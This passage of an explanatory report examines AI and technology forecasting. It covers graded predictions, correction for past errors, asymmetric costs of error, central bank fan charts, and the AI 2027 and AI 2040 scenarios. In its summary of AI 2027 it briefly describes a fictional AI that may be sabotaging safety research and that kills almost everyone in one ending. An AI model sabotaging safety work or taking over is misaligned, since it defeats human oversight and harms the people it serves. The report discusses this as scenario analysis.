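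| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on the first two, so the typical forecasts were further out. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Progress in mathematics came sooner than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a major open problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

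For the most part, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and Todd thinks only slightly. What they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. At the upper end, that is a year late and three times as long as they said. Whether this is a small error depends on whether the delay stays at a year for longer forecasts or grows in proportion, the same question that divided Kokotajlo and Erdil over Hofstadter's law. The scenario *AI 2027* was also too fast overall. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace in 2025, and nearer 75 per cent on data available by July 2026. But the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

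Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent speedup would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, had good reason to favour long-run trends, because their cost forecasts improved as they used longer histories, up to the 16 years they could test. Second, Todd misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step on the relevant scale as one from 10 to 20, but Todd had treated it as more like a step from 10 to 12.

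The timing of this review makes the lean towards low forecasts look stronger than it is. The review appeared in October 2026, and most of the forecasts in the table were for the end of the year, so they could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Todd's one forecast that may prove too optimistic, $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, had not yet been settled. Early grading can't explain a score of 94 per cent against a forecast of 32 per cent, but it makes the number of misses on each side a poor measure of the lean.

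### Which forecasts people grade

A different choice of forecasts gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026, five of its twelve predictions had been settled. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were all too early: that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, that it would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

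Todd's grades and the ledger's cover the same technology over much the same period, but they differ because the forecasts were collected differently. Startling predictions attract more attention, and "AI will transform this profession within five years" is more startling than "it will take thirty". Bold predictions with near dates also settle first. A prediction for 2025 could be marked as a failure on 1 January 2026, but a prediction that something will take until 2054 can be settled early only if it happens sooner, which would make the prediction too pessimistic. A collection of predictions whose deadlines have passed will therefore contain many dates that were too early and few that were too late.

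Scoring a forecast only as a hit or miss also omits the size of the error. The prediction about radiologists was for 2021 and was still wrong five years later, but it would get the same score as a prediction that came true three months late.

The panel surveys avoid much of this, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and grade every one they can. Some questions still drop out. AI Digest had also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category before the year ended. Summaries of the results can also be disputed. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (February 2026), Good Judgment complained that the Forecasting Research Institute's blog post on AI's forecasting ability left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in how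 AI's forecasting ability is judged.

The best-known energy forecasts are a biased sample, because people retell the ones they find interesting. Analysts have charted the IEA's underestimates of solar power so often that the chart has become a joke in the industry. The agency's forecasts of total energy demand, which were largely right, get little attention, and the decades of forecasts that underestimated the cost of nuclear power are much less famous than the solar ones. A forecaster who learned about past errors from well-known examples would conclude that official bodies always underestimate new technology, when that is true only of solar power in one period.

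### Correcting for past misses

Past one-sided errors justify moving a forecast's median only if the next forecast will contain the same error. BloombergNEF's early-year solar forecasts had run about 10 per cent low, so in December 2025 someone could have raised its 2026 forecast from 649 gigawatts to about 720. With 556 gigawatts now expected, the original forecast is 17 per cent too high, and the corrected one would be 30 per cent too high. The past errors were real and spanned many years, but the conditions behind them ended when Chinese provinces ran short of buyers for midday power.

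Some forecasters also correct their past mistakes. After years of very low figures, the EIA's 2018 outlook assumed cheaper solar cells and longer tax breaks, and projected a ninefold rise in US solar generation by 2040. Scaling up that forecast to allow for the agency's pessimism would have meant correcting for assumptions it had just dropped. Todd fixed both of the mistakes described above by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then. However, *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies in which many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

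It helps to know why the old forecasts missed. If an agency assumed that tax credits would expire, a reader can check whether the new outlook still assumes it. If nobody knows the reason, a partial correction makes sense. Suppose that 70 per cent of a forecaster's past milestones arrived before her medians, in a record long enough to trust, and she thinks it equally likely that she has removed the cause and that she hasn't. The chance that the next one arrives before her stated median is then

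$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

She should move her median earlier, to roughly the date she had called her 40th percentile. If her distribution is narrow, that may be a shift of only months.

For AI, the record supports correcting some forecasts more than others. Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 for benchmark scores and mathematics were mostly too low, so someone still using the slower trend from before 2024 has good reason to move her dates earlier. The same results give her much less reason to bring forward the date when she expects AI to do most jobs. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Adoption also depends on regulators, customers and employers, as it did for driverless cars.

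Forecasters who correct for underestimating revenue could quickly go too far. The AI Digest respondents underestimated 2025 revenue by almost half. Scaling up the superforecasters' $90 billion forecast for the end of 2026 by the same factor gives $171 billion. Todd, who had no such formula, forecast $225 billion for a somewhat broader group of companies. If that group's revenue is below $225 billion at the end of 2026, Todd will have been too optimistic about the quantity that enthusiasts had most underestimated a year before.

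## Should unequal costs of error change the forecast?

A power-grid operator has to build a cable to connect a new kind of power station. If the station is ready first, leaving it idle costs $4 million a year. If the cable is ready first, leaving it idle costs $1 million a year. She should aim to finish the cable well before her median date for the station, because being late costs more than being early. But the costs should not change her forecast, because they are not evidence about when the station will be ready.

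### The readiness rule

Let $T$ be the arrival date and $r$ the date by which she plans to be ready. Each year of being unprepared costs $a$, and each year of preparing too soon costs $b$. Delaying $r$ a little costs her at the rate $a$ if the technology has already arrived, and saves her money at the rate $b$ if it hasn't. She should keep delaying until the expected cost equals the expected saving:

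$$a\,P(T \le r) = b\,[1 - P(T \le r)] \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(T \le r) = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

For the cable, $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 1, so she should be ready by her 20th percentile, the date with a 20 per cent chance of earlier arrival. The median would be the right date only if $a$ and $b$ were equal. The table applies the rule to the hypothetical technology from the start of the report, assuming the probability of arrival is spread evenly within each period.

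| Cost of a year unprepared, against a year too soon | Percentile | Be ready by |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10th | End of year 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 20th | Middle of year 2 |
| 1 to 1 | 50th (median) | End of year 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 75th | End of year 10 |

If the station had these arrival dates, finishing the cable by the middle of year 2 would have an expected cost of about $8.1 million, compared with $10.3 million for finishing by the median date. She would also be ready too early four times out of five, so people who judge her by a single outcome will probably think she wasted money.

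Greater uncertainty in both directions can move the readiness date even when the median stays the same. Suppose her forecast follows a bell curve centred on year 10. With a standard deviation of three years, the 20th percentile is 7.5 years away. If she becomes less sure and the standard deviation doubles, the 20th percentile is 5 years away. If preparing too soon were the worse mistake, the same uncertainty would move her readiness date later.

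The rule can also make disagreement about medians less important. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder, the three medians span more than two years, but the 10th percentiles all fall in the first half of 2027. An organisation with costs of 9 to 1 would get nearly the same date from any of the three. It would then subtract its preparation time, which might mean starting at once.

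If being unprepared on the day of arrival causes a single loss $L$, however long the delay, the right date to be ready depends on the hazard rate, which is the yearly chance of arrival given that it hasn't happened yet. When the hazard rate rises over time, she should be ready once it reaches $b/L$, where $b$ is the yearly cost of standing ready. If the loss is 20 times that cost, the threshold is 5 per cent a year.

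### Shading the forecast

A forecaster who expects the invented technology by the end of year 4 might announce the middle of year 2 to be safe. That date reflects her own costs of error, but other people will think it is when she expects the technology. A manufacturer with costs of 1 to 3 needs her 75th percentile and can't work it out from the date she gave. A cautious planner who takes that date for a median will add a second safety margin to the one she already included.

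Shading a forecast to protect credibility has the same drawback, and it isn't clear which way to shade. In the replies to Ord's essay on AI timelines, one reader argued that leading AI forecasters should publish somewhat later dates, because the public will dismiss them if a named year passes without incident. Another answered that it could be just as prudent to warn people of serious risks that may come sooner than they expect. Both could be right about the effects of publicity, but neither argument is evidence about when the technology will arrive. People who know that a forecaster shades her dates, but not in which direction, cannot correct for the shading.

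Professional forecasters may also care about their reputation with clients. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, describe theoretical models in which forecasters mainly want clients to think they are skilful. In those models, what forecasters publish may be a biased account of what they know.

### When a rational forecaster looks biased

Economists have studied unequal costs for decades, mostly to find out whether forecasters who consistently err in one direction are making mistakes. Granger (1969), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, pointed out that the usual theory measures the cost of an error by its square, which treats errors in both directions alike. Business costs are often lopsided. A company that underestimates demand loses sales and customers, while one that overestimates it pays for extra production and storage.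 To allow for this, Granger suggested adding a constant to the forecast. A later working paper, *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, showed that the best adjustment generally varies over time because it depends on how uncertain the forecaster is, as in the bell-curve example above.

A forecaster who deliberately leans towards the less costly error will look biased to anyone who assumes equal costs. Elliott and colleagues tested this on 108 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, each with at least 20 quarterly forecasts of economic growth. Ninety had predicted too little growth on average. A standard test, which assumes equal costs, rejected rationality for nearly 30 per cent of the 108. When the researchers allowed the costs to differ, the rejections fell to about 5 per cent, roughly what chance would produce. A modest difference in costs, with overpredicting growth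 as the more costly error, was enough to explain the drop.

In *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002), the same economists had found a stronger bias in 20 years of International Monetary Fund forecasts of government deficits. For Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, the current-year forecast was too high in 15 or 17 of the 20 years, depending on the country. Such forecasts would be rational if underestimating a deficit were at least three times as bad as overestimating it.

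This defence is easy to abuse. If 80 per cent of technologies arrive after a forecaster's stated dates, she may be too optimistic, or she may be reporting 20th percentiles because her costs are 4 to 1. The count alone can't distinguish the two, and some ratio of costs would excuse any other imbalance. The economists' tests can do a little more because they also check whether, after allowing for the costs, information available at the time predicts the errors. However, Elliott and colleagues warn that their test is probably weak with so few forecasts per person, so the low rejection rate is not strong evidence that the forecasters were rational.

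Forecasts can look irrational even under a test that allows for unequal costs of error. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Oil Price Forecasting under Asymmetric Loss*, found that overestimating the price was the worse error for the oil forecasters they studied, but that allowing for this did not necessarily make the forecasts look rational. The asymmetry can also change over time. FORRT's *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2020 study that largely upheld the economists' method but found that the European Commission's preferences had become more symmetric. Continuing to correct the Commission's forecasts for the earlier asymmetry would therefore have overcorrected them.

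For arrival dates, the simplest remedy is to have the forecaster state her median and her costs separately, before anyone knows the outcome.

### How central banks report lopsided risk

Households, investors and governments use the forecasts that central banks publish for different purposes, so the banks have tried several ways to show that the risks are greater on one side of a forecast. The Bank of England's best-known device is the *fan chart*, which shows a central projection of, for example, inflation, surrounded by bands that widen further into the future. If the Bank thinks inflation is more likely to come in above the projection than below it, it can widen the upper side of the fan without moving the central line.

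The central line is therefore not always a median. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets British interest rates, says in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) that the projection was meant to show the most likely path. Suppose that each side of the fan is half a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_1$ below the projection and $\sigma_2$ above it, and that the two halves meet at the same height. The chance that the outcome exceeds the projection is then

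$$\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2}$$

which is two in three if the upper side is twice as wide.

The charts have a mixed record. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found the inflation fans fairly well calibrated and the economic growth fans less so. A statistical method did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024. He advised it to drop the charts, describe uncertainty more in words and add scenarios, according to investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake’s recommendations* (2024).

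Taylor thinks critics have been too hard on the fan chart. He thinks its main faults were that the central forecast and the skew were sometimes wrong, and that the Bank mixed statistics about past errors with ad hoc judgements. He argues that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", because leaving out the picture doesn't make the future more certain.

In April 2026, during an energy crisis, the Bank went further and published three scenarios with no central forecast. Taylor objects that scenarios can't replace a baseline or supply its probabilities. He also cites former committee member Charles Goodhart's warning that people tend to treat the middle one of an odd number of scenarios as central. This would have misled them in April, because the usual baseline, as Taylor reconstructed it, fell between the two milder scenarios, while the third assumed energy prices at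 about the 95th percentile. By November, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again had a central projection, with one scenario of higher inflation and another of weaker demand.

The Federal Reserve has long used a simpler method. It asks its policymakers for their projections, then asks separately whether they think the risks to each are weighted upward, weighted downward or broadly balanced, and whether the uncertainty is greater or smaller than usual. A policymaker can therefore report more uncertainty without implying that her projection is too high or too low.

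Forecasters of technology could borrow both methods. To draw a fan, they need only three numbers: the most likely date and the spread on each side. Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology will most likely arrive in 10 years, with a standard deviation of two years on the early side and six on the late side. The formula gives a 75 per cent chance that it arrives after year 10. Her median is about 12.6 years away and her 20th percentile about 9.5, so the grid operator and the manufacturer can each find the date they need. She would need a fourth number for the chance that the technology never arrives.

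The Federal Reserve's question needs a more careful answer when the forecast is a median arrival date. A forecaster who answers "weighted towards later" should specify what she means. If she thinks the technology is more likely to arrive after her median than before it, she should move the median later. She may mean only that it could arrive more years after the median than before it, which is true of nearly every such forecast.

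### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord's essay for Forethought applies similar reasoning to AI. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He recommends reporting such a range instead of a single year, partly because most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

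One reader replied that a distribution means little to most of his friends, and that people he had told "between 2030 and 2040" seemed to find it uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, since American students are already used to similar ranges for university admission scores. Either version lets people plan for more than one date.

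Others objected that Ord's milestone, transformative change, covers events that might come years apart. His examples include AI that could take over, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. Ord answered that a precise milestone, such as automating 99 per cent of remote jobs, would require a second forecast of how it relates to the real deadline for finishing safety work. He has a point, because the readiness rule depends on the date when being unprepared starts to cause harm. But a forecast like his may be wide partly because it combines several events.

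Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing a wide range of credible dates. One is to pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who ignores a 20 per cent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which may not happen until it is too late to do much. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge against early arrival by giving it more weight in their plans than its probability alone would justify.

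He is less sure that people who already work on AI risk need this advice. They may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and be betting on it, doing too little work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. He gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He sees a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. He concedes that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours work that produces results soon.

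The estimate that the book would keep 80 per cent of its value depends heavily on the forecast. One critic in the replies put the chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years at 50 per cent. If that were the deadline, the book would keep only half its value. This critic also thought most people should focus on early arrival, even if it isn't the most likely case, because it is more dangerous and because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less.

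How much more effective such work would have to be depends on the chance that AI arrives early. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years, and another helps only if it arrives later. With Ord's one in five chance, the first project must do more than four times as much good when it helps as the second does when it helps to be the better choice. With the critic's even chance, it only has to do more good than the second.

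The critic expected work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI came late. If it then did half as much good as the long-term project, the required advantage on Ord's figures would fall from four times to two. Another reader doubted that such work is harmless, arguing that the belief that AI could come soon has helped companies such as Anthropic justify advancing the technology to make it safe. If AI came late and the early project did a quarter as much harm as the long-term project did good, the required advantage would rise to five times.

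## Why publish a detailed scenario that its authors expect to be wrong?

A range of dates lets people plan for early and late arrival, but it doesn't describe what the years before arrival would be like. Some forecasters therefore write scenarios, which are dated, detailed stories of one possible future. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents take over most of its programming in early 2027, and China steals a copy of them. Later that year, after signs that OpenBrain's newest AI may be sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings, depending on the vote, and in both AI becomes far better than people at every mental task. If the committee votes to continue, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030, whereas a vote to slow down leaves a small group of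 people in control.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is predictive accuracy, but they call the task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go.

### Twenty likely steps

Suppose a scenario has twenty steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that they all happen is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

The story has an 88 per cent chance of going wrong somewhere, even though its writer was right to expect every step. Each step would need a probability of about 96.6 per cent for the whole story to have an even chance of coming true.

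Real scenarios have many more than twenty steps, and some of the steps are unlikely. The plot of *AI 2027*, for example, depends on its AI having a particular goal. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Adding a step with a 15 per cent chance to the twenty-step example would cut the probability of the whole story from 12 per cent to under 2.

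The scenario may still be more likely than any other equally detailed one. If its twenty steps are independent, each is 90 per cent likely, and each can fail in only one way, the full scenario has a 12 per cent chance of happening. A version in which only the seventh step fails has a 1.4 per cent chance. One of the alternatives will probably happen, but only because there are so many of them. The scenario's broad claims can also be right when some of its details are wrong. If only three of the twenty steps matter to a reader's decision, there is a 73 per cent chance that all three happen.

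So a wrong detail is a poor reason to dismiss a scenario. But this also lets its writers decide afterwards that the steps that failed were not the important ones. To prevent that, they have to mark the important steps in advance, which is hard to do within a story. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes that readers can't tell which parts of a scenario its writers are confident about, or which parts the conclusions depend on. Statements like "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would make the story tedious to read, so *AI 2027* uses footnotes and supplements to provide this information. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page also names April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction, because after that governments would consider extreme moves.

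### Why the likeliest path tends to finish early

Errors of detail would not bias the date if they were as likely to speed up the story as to slow it down, but the way people write scenarios makes this doubtful. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, and then scrapped the draft and did it again.

Suppose a forecaster works through the twenty steps this way. Each step has a 90 per cent chance of taking the three months she expects and a 10 per cent chance of taking a year longer. In her story every step goes as expected, so the technology arrives in five years.

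| Steps delayed | Arrival | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 12% |
| One | 6 years | 27% |
| Two | 7 years | 29% |
| Three | 8 years | 19% |
| Four or more | 9 years or later | 13% |

The median is seven years, which is also the most likely date, because two delays can fall among twenty steps in 190 ways, while there is only one way to have no delays. The most likely story therefore does not have to end on the most likely date.

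If shortcuts were as common as delays and saved as much time as delays added, the scenario would end on the median date. A three-month step can't finish a year early, but one discovery might make several steps unnecessary. Whether the scenario's timeline is too early therefore depends on the balance of delays and shortcuts, as with any other forecast.

Rare events cause a similar problem. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a 3 per cent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for each month will never include such an event, but the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63 per cent. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have had more of these events, although critics could have pointed out that each was very unlikely. If most of them would cause delays, as Harms argued, leaving them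 out makes the story too fast.

Giving each stage its median length doesn't solve this. At the time of the interview, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about 2032, and his median for the time from there until AI matches top experts was 1.25 years. A story built from those two figures would reach expert-level AI in 2033, but his median for expert-level AI was about 2035, because his forecasts for both stages have long tails on the late side.

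### Choosing the year

The group chose 2027 partly because of when it started writing. That year was Kokotajlo's median when work on the first draft began in early 2024, but his median was 2028 by the time of publication. Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that the group kept the date because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events have only about a one in five chance of moving that fast or faster.

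Some readers thought the group should have picked 2029 or 2030. One found it slightly disingenuous to use a year earlier than the authors' medians. A co-author replied that the most likely year is a fair choice if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and changing the dates in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The co-author also wanted, in part, to warn people that big changes could come very soon, but conceded that a date between the authors' views would probably have been reasonable.

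Choosing the median date can make a story much less likely. To end the twenty-step story in year 7, the forecaster has to pick two steps to delay, and any particular pair has a 0.15 per cent chance of being the only two delayed. Her new story has a more representative date but is 81 times less likely than the original.

Slowing the story down makes it less plausible only when the writer's doubts are about separate accidents. If she is mainly unsure how fast the whole field will move, she can tell the same story at a slower pace and it will be just as plausible. Much of the group's uncertainty was of this kind, including its uncertainty about how quickly AI time horizons would grow. A story set a year or two later would have been at least as good a guide to what the group believed, so the readers' objection seems right, and keeping 2027 mainly saved the group work.

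### What writing the story can reveal

Lifland told AXRP that many people talked about AI taking over without working out what would happen. When the group tried, it ran into problems that a summary would have hidden. The authors wanted the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* to work even if making AI safe required a slowdown much longer than two or three months. They could not write a version that seemed politically realistic, so humanity gets lucky in the published ending.

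Something similar happened with the group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. While drafting it, the group wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that neither could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added an earlier crash programme to develop it, and the AI Futures Project reports that this changed its own policy priorities.

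*AI 2040* is a recommendation, so it won't have failed as a forecast if no pause happens. But the AI Futures Project presents the effects of the agreement as predictions. Most of these are hard to check because they can be proved wrong only if governments follow the plan.

The group also recommends testing other people's policies by trying to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes things better. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must choose between continuing with an AI it may not be able to control and stopping, which would lose its two-month lead over a Chinese rival. A law making companies liable for harm might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it does little to solve this problem. The group admits that liability might work well in a story about criminals misusing AI. A policy's failure in one scenario therefore matters less if that scenario is unlikely. The group treats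 passing the test as a minimum requirement, and compares it to asking for a blueprint from a firm bidding for a building contract.

Part of the test is asking whether everyone in the story acts in their own interest. One reader objected that real leaders often act on ego or whim. Kokotajlo replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that a plan may depend on a leader behaving irrationally, but its author should then explain why that is likely.

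### Making disagreement specific

The AI Futures Project also wanted people to argue with the scenario. It promised $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for writing a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offered to bet against people who disagreed.

*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* is an example of the kind of criticism the scenario was meant to invite. The reviewer questioned the claim that AI would make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster in early 2026, and asked why the figure wasn't 10 per cent. Drawing on experience in software development, the reviewer argued that programmers can already write code quickly and that the hard part is knowing what to write. The reviewer also found it fairly plausible that most of OpenBrain's staff would stop being useful, but expected this to happen decades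 later than June 2027. Someone then asked why it would take decades rather than years or centuries. People could not have argued in this much detail about a claim like "AI will transform research".

But Lifland told AXRP that the alternative scenarios people submitted were less exciting than the group had hoped, and that he wished more people had built on the original. The most useful corrections he mentioned, from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, were to the timelines model published with the scenario. The model could have attracted those corrections without the story, though it would probably have had fewer readers.

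Detailed claims are also easier to grade later. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with predicting AI systems that reason in written steps, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping restrictions on AI chip exports. *Introducing AI 2027* also lists some misses. The restrictions came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen.

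This is an impressive record for one scenario, but it is weak evidence that writing scenarios is a reliable way to forecast. People still discuss this scenario because its predictions turned out well. Anyone judging the method would also need to include the forgotten scenarios from 2021.

### Scenarios that are not forecasts

For most of their history, scenarios were not meant to be accurate. Herman Kahn developed the practice in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold so that planners would think through decisions they preferred to avoid. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues brought the method to the oil company Shell. Before the 1973 oil crisis, they wrote contrasting stories about the oil market, including one in which prices rose sharply. Wack wanted the stories to change how managers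 understood their business, and did not claim to know what oil would cost.

Governments and think tanks now use sets of scenarios in the same way for AI. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions, so planners should also look for strategies that work in several plausible futures. In June 2026, GO-Science, a British government office, published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five scenarios for policy makers to test their plans against. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government.

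*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers a larger set of five scenarios with two endings each. In one, "Plateau", AI runs short of good training data and settles into narrow uses. One ending is a mild slump in which cheap AI spreads widely, and the other is a wave of cybercrime using AI that anyone can download.

The Centre for Future Generations built its set of scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The researchers discarded the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future. They considered giving each scenario a probability but decided not to, because they wanted policy makers to take each one seriously instead of asking which was most likely.

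### Can a set of scenarios restore the balance?

Readers of several scenarios are less likely to mistake one of them for a prediction. But including both fast and slow scenarios does not by itself make a set balanced. In the think tank's set, progress is gradual in two scenarios and faster in three. A reader who weighted all five equally would infer a 60 per cent chance of fast progress, although nobody had estimated that chance.

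The Centre for Future Generations also didn't choose its scenarios by how likely they were. It left out futures in which powerful AI is free to download and nobody misuses it on a large scale, which it considered plausible but less useful to policy makers than a story about misuse. That is a sensible way to prepare for trouble, but anyone who treats the set as a representative sample of possible futures will expect too much trouble. Britain's GO-Science would face a different problem if it tried to assign probabilities to its five scenarios. It describes them as not mutually exclusive, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 per cent.

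The scenarios in different sets are not independent either. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre also used figures from *AI 2027* to cap the computing power assumed in its scenarios.

A forecaster who wants a set of scenarios to reflect her beliefs about dates can choose the dates first. If she writes three scenarios that end at the 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles of her forecast, each can stand for a third of the probability. For the invented technology in the report's first table, they would end early in year 2, at the end of year 4 and in year 16. Goodhart warns that people treat the middle scenario as the central one, which would do no harm here because it would end at her median date. She would still have to choose the events in each scenario, and they would be as unlikely as those in any other detailed scenario.

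Larsen (2026) wants to go further in *Plan A* and build a large set of competing scenarios, some that predict and some that recommend. These would help people compare plans, but they would also need probabilities to help people judge what is likely. The Centre for Future Generations itself recommends that governments combine scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

### Why detailed stories seem too likely

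Adding a detail to a story can only make it less probable, but it often makes people think it is more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982 and published the results the next year. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations that year.

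The invasion and the suspension of relations together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended whenever both happen. Yet the geometric mean of the analysts' estimates was 0.47 per cent for both together and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

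Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The result doesn't show which estimate was wrong. The first group may not have thought of an invasion and so put the chance of a suspension too low. A scenario can correct this kind of error by showing readers a route to an outcome they had wrongly thought impossible. They should then raise their estimate for the outcome in general, and give the particular story a lower probability than the outcome.

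Writing more stories can make the problem worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists to imagine different futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. As they worked out in detail how each outcome could happen, they gave higher probabilities to more of the outcomes, until the total came to well over 100 per cent. The effect was stronger among people who drew on many ideas, although they were generally better forecasters than people who relied on one big idea. Their willingness to take each possibility seriously seems to have inflated their estimates.

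A forecaster can check for this by adding up her probabilities. Suppose she gives three outcomes 50, 30 and 20 per cent, writes a story about each, and then raises them to 60, 45 and 35. The total is now 140 per cent. If she divides each figure by 1.4, she gets 43, 32 and 25 per cent. The stories have still changed her forecast, but the increases for the second and third outcomes are now offset by a decrease for the first. Someone who writes or reads only one story can't catch the error this way, because nothing forces them to work out which other futures have become less likely.

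The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. It warns that people may overestimate the chance of a scenario because they have pictured it in detail, and that writing one can make authors more confident while they are still confused about the parts they glossed over. It thinks the biggest risk may be relying too much on one scenario. Its main defence is that abstract arguments hide even more confusion, and that outside reviewers can find the gaps in a story more easily. The difficulties with the pause in *AI 2040* support using a story to check whether a plan makes sense, but not to judge how probable a future is, which is what Tversky, Kahneman and Tetlock studied.

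### How 2027 became a prediction

Many people who heard about *AI 2027* concluded that its authors were sure of the date. The AI Futures Project added a note to the scenario's introduction in November 2025 to correct this, but in January 2026 it complained that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had still implied that it was confident about 2027.

In the scenario, people die in 2030, and only in one of the two endings, but a headline in *Inc* claimed that an AI expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. Lifland told AXRP that he thinks the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone is less than 50 per cent. The group accepted some responsibility for the confusion over its dates because it had not reported its medians very prominently.

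Some readers also mistook the scenario's date for a confident forecast. When one accused Kokotajlo of having told everyone that only a year or two remained, he called this uncharitable and pointed to the group's probability distributions and later medians. The reader replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that many people took 2027 as a confident claim because Kokotajlo had become known for that number, and suggested putting the group's changing forecast on the front page.

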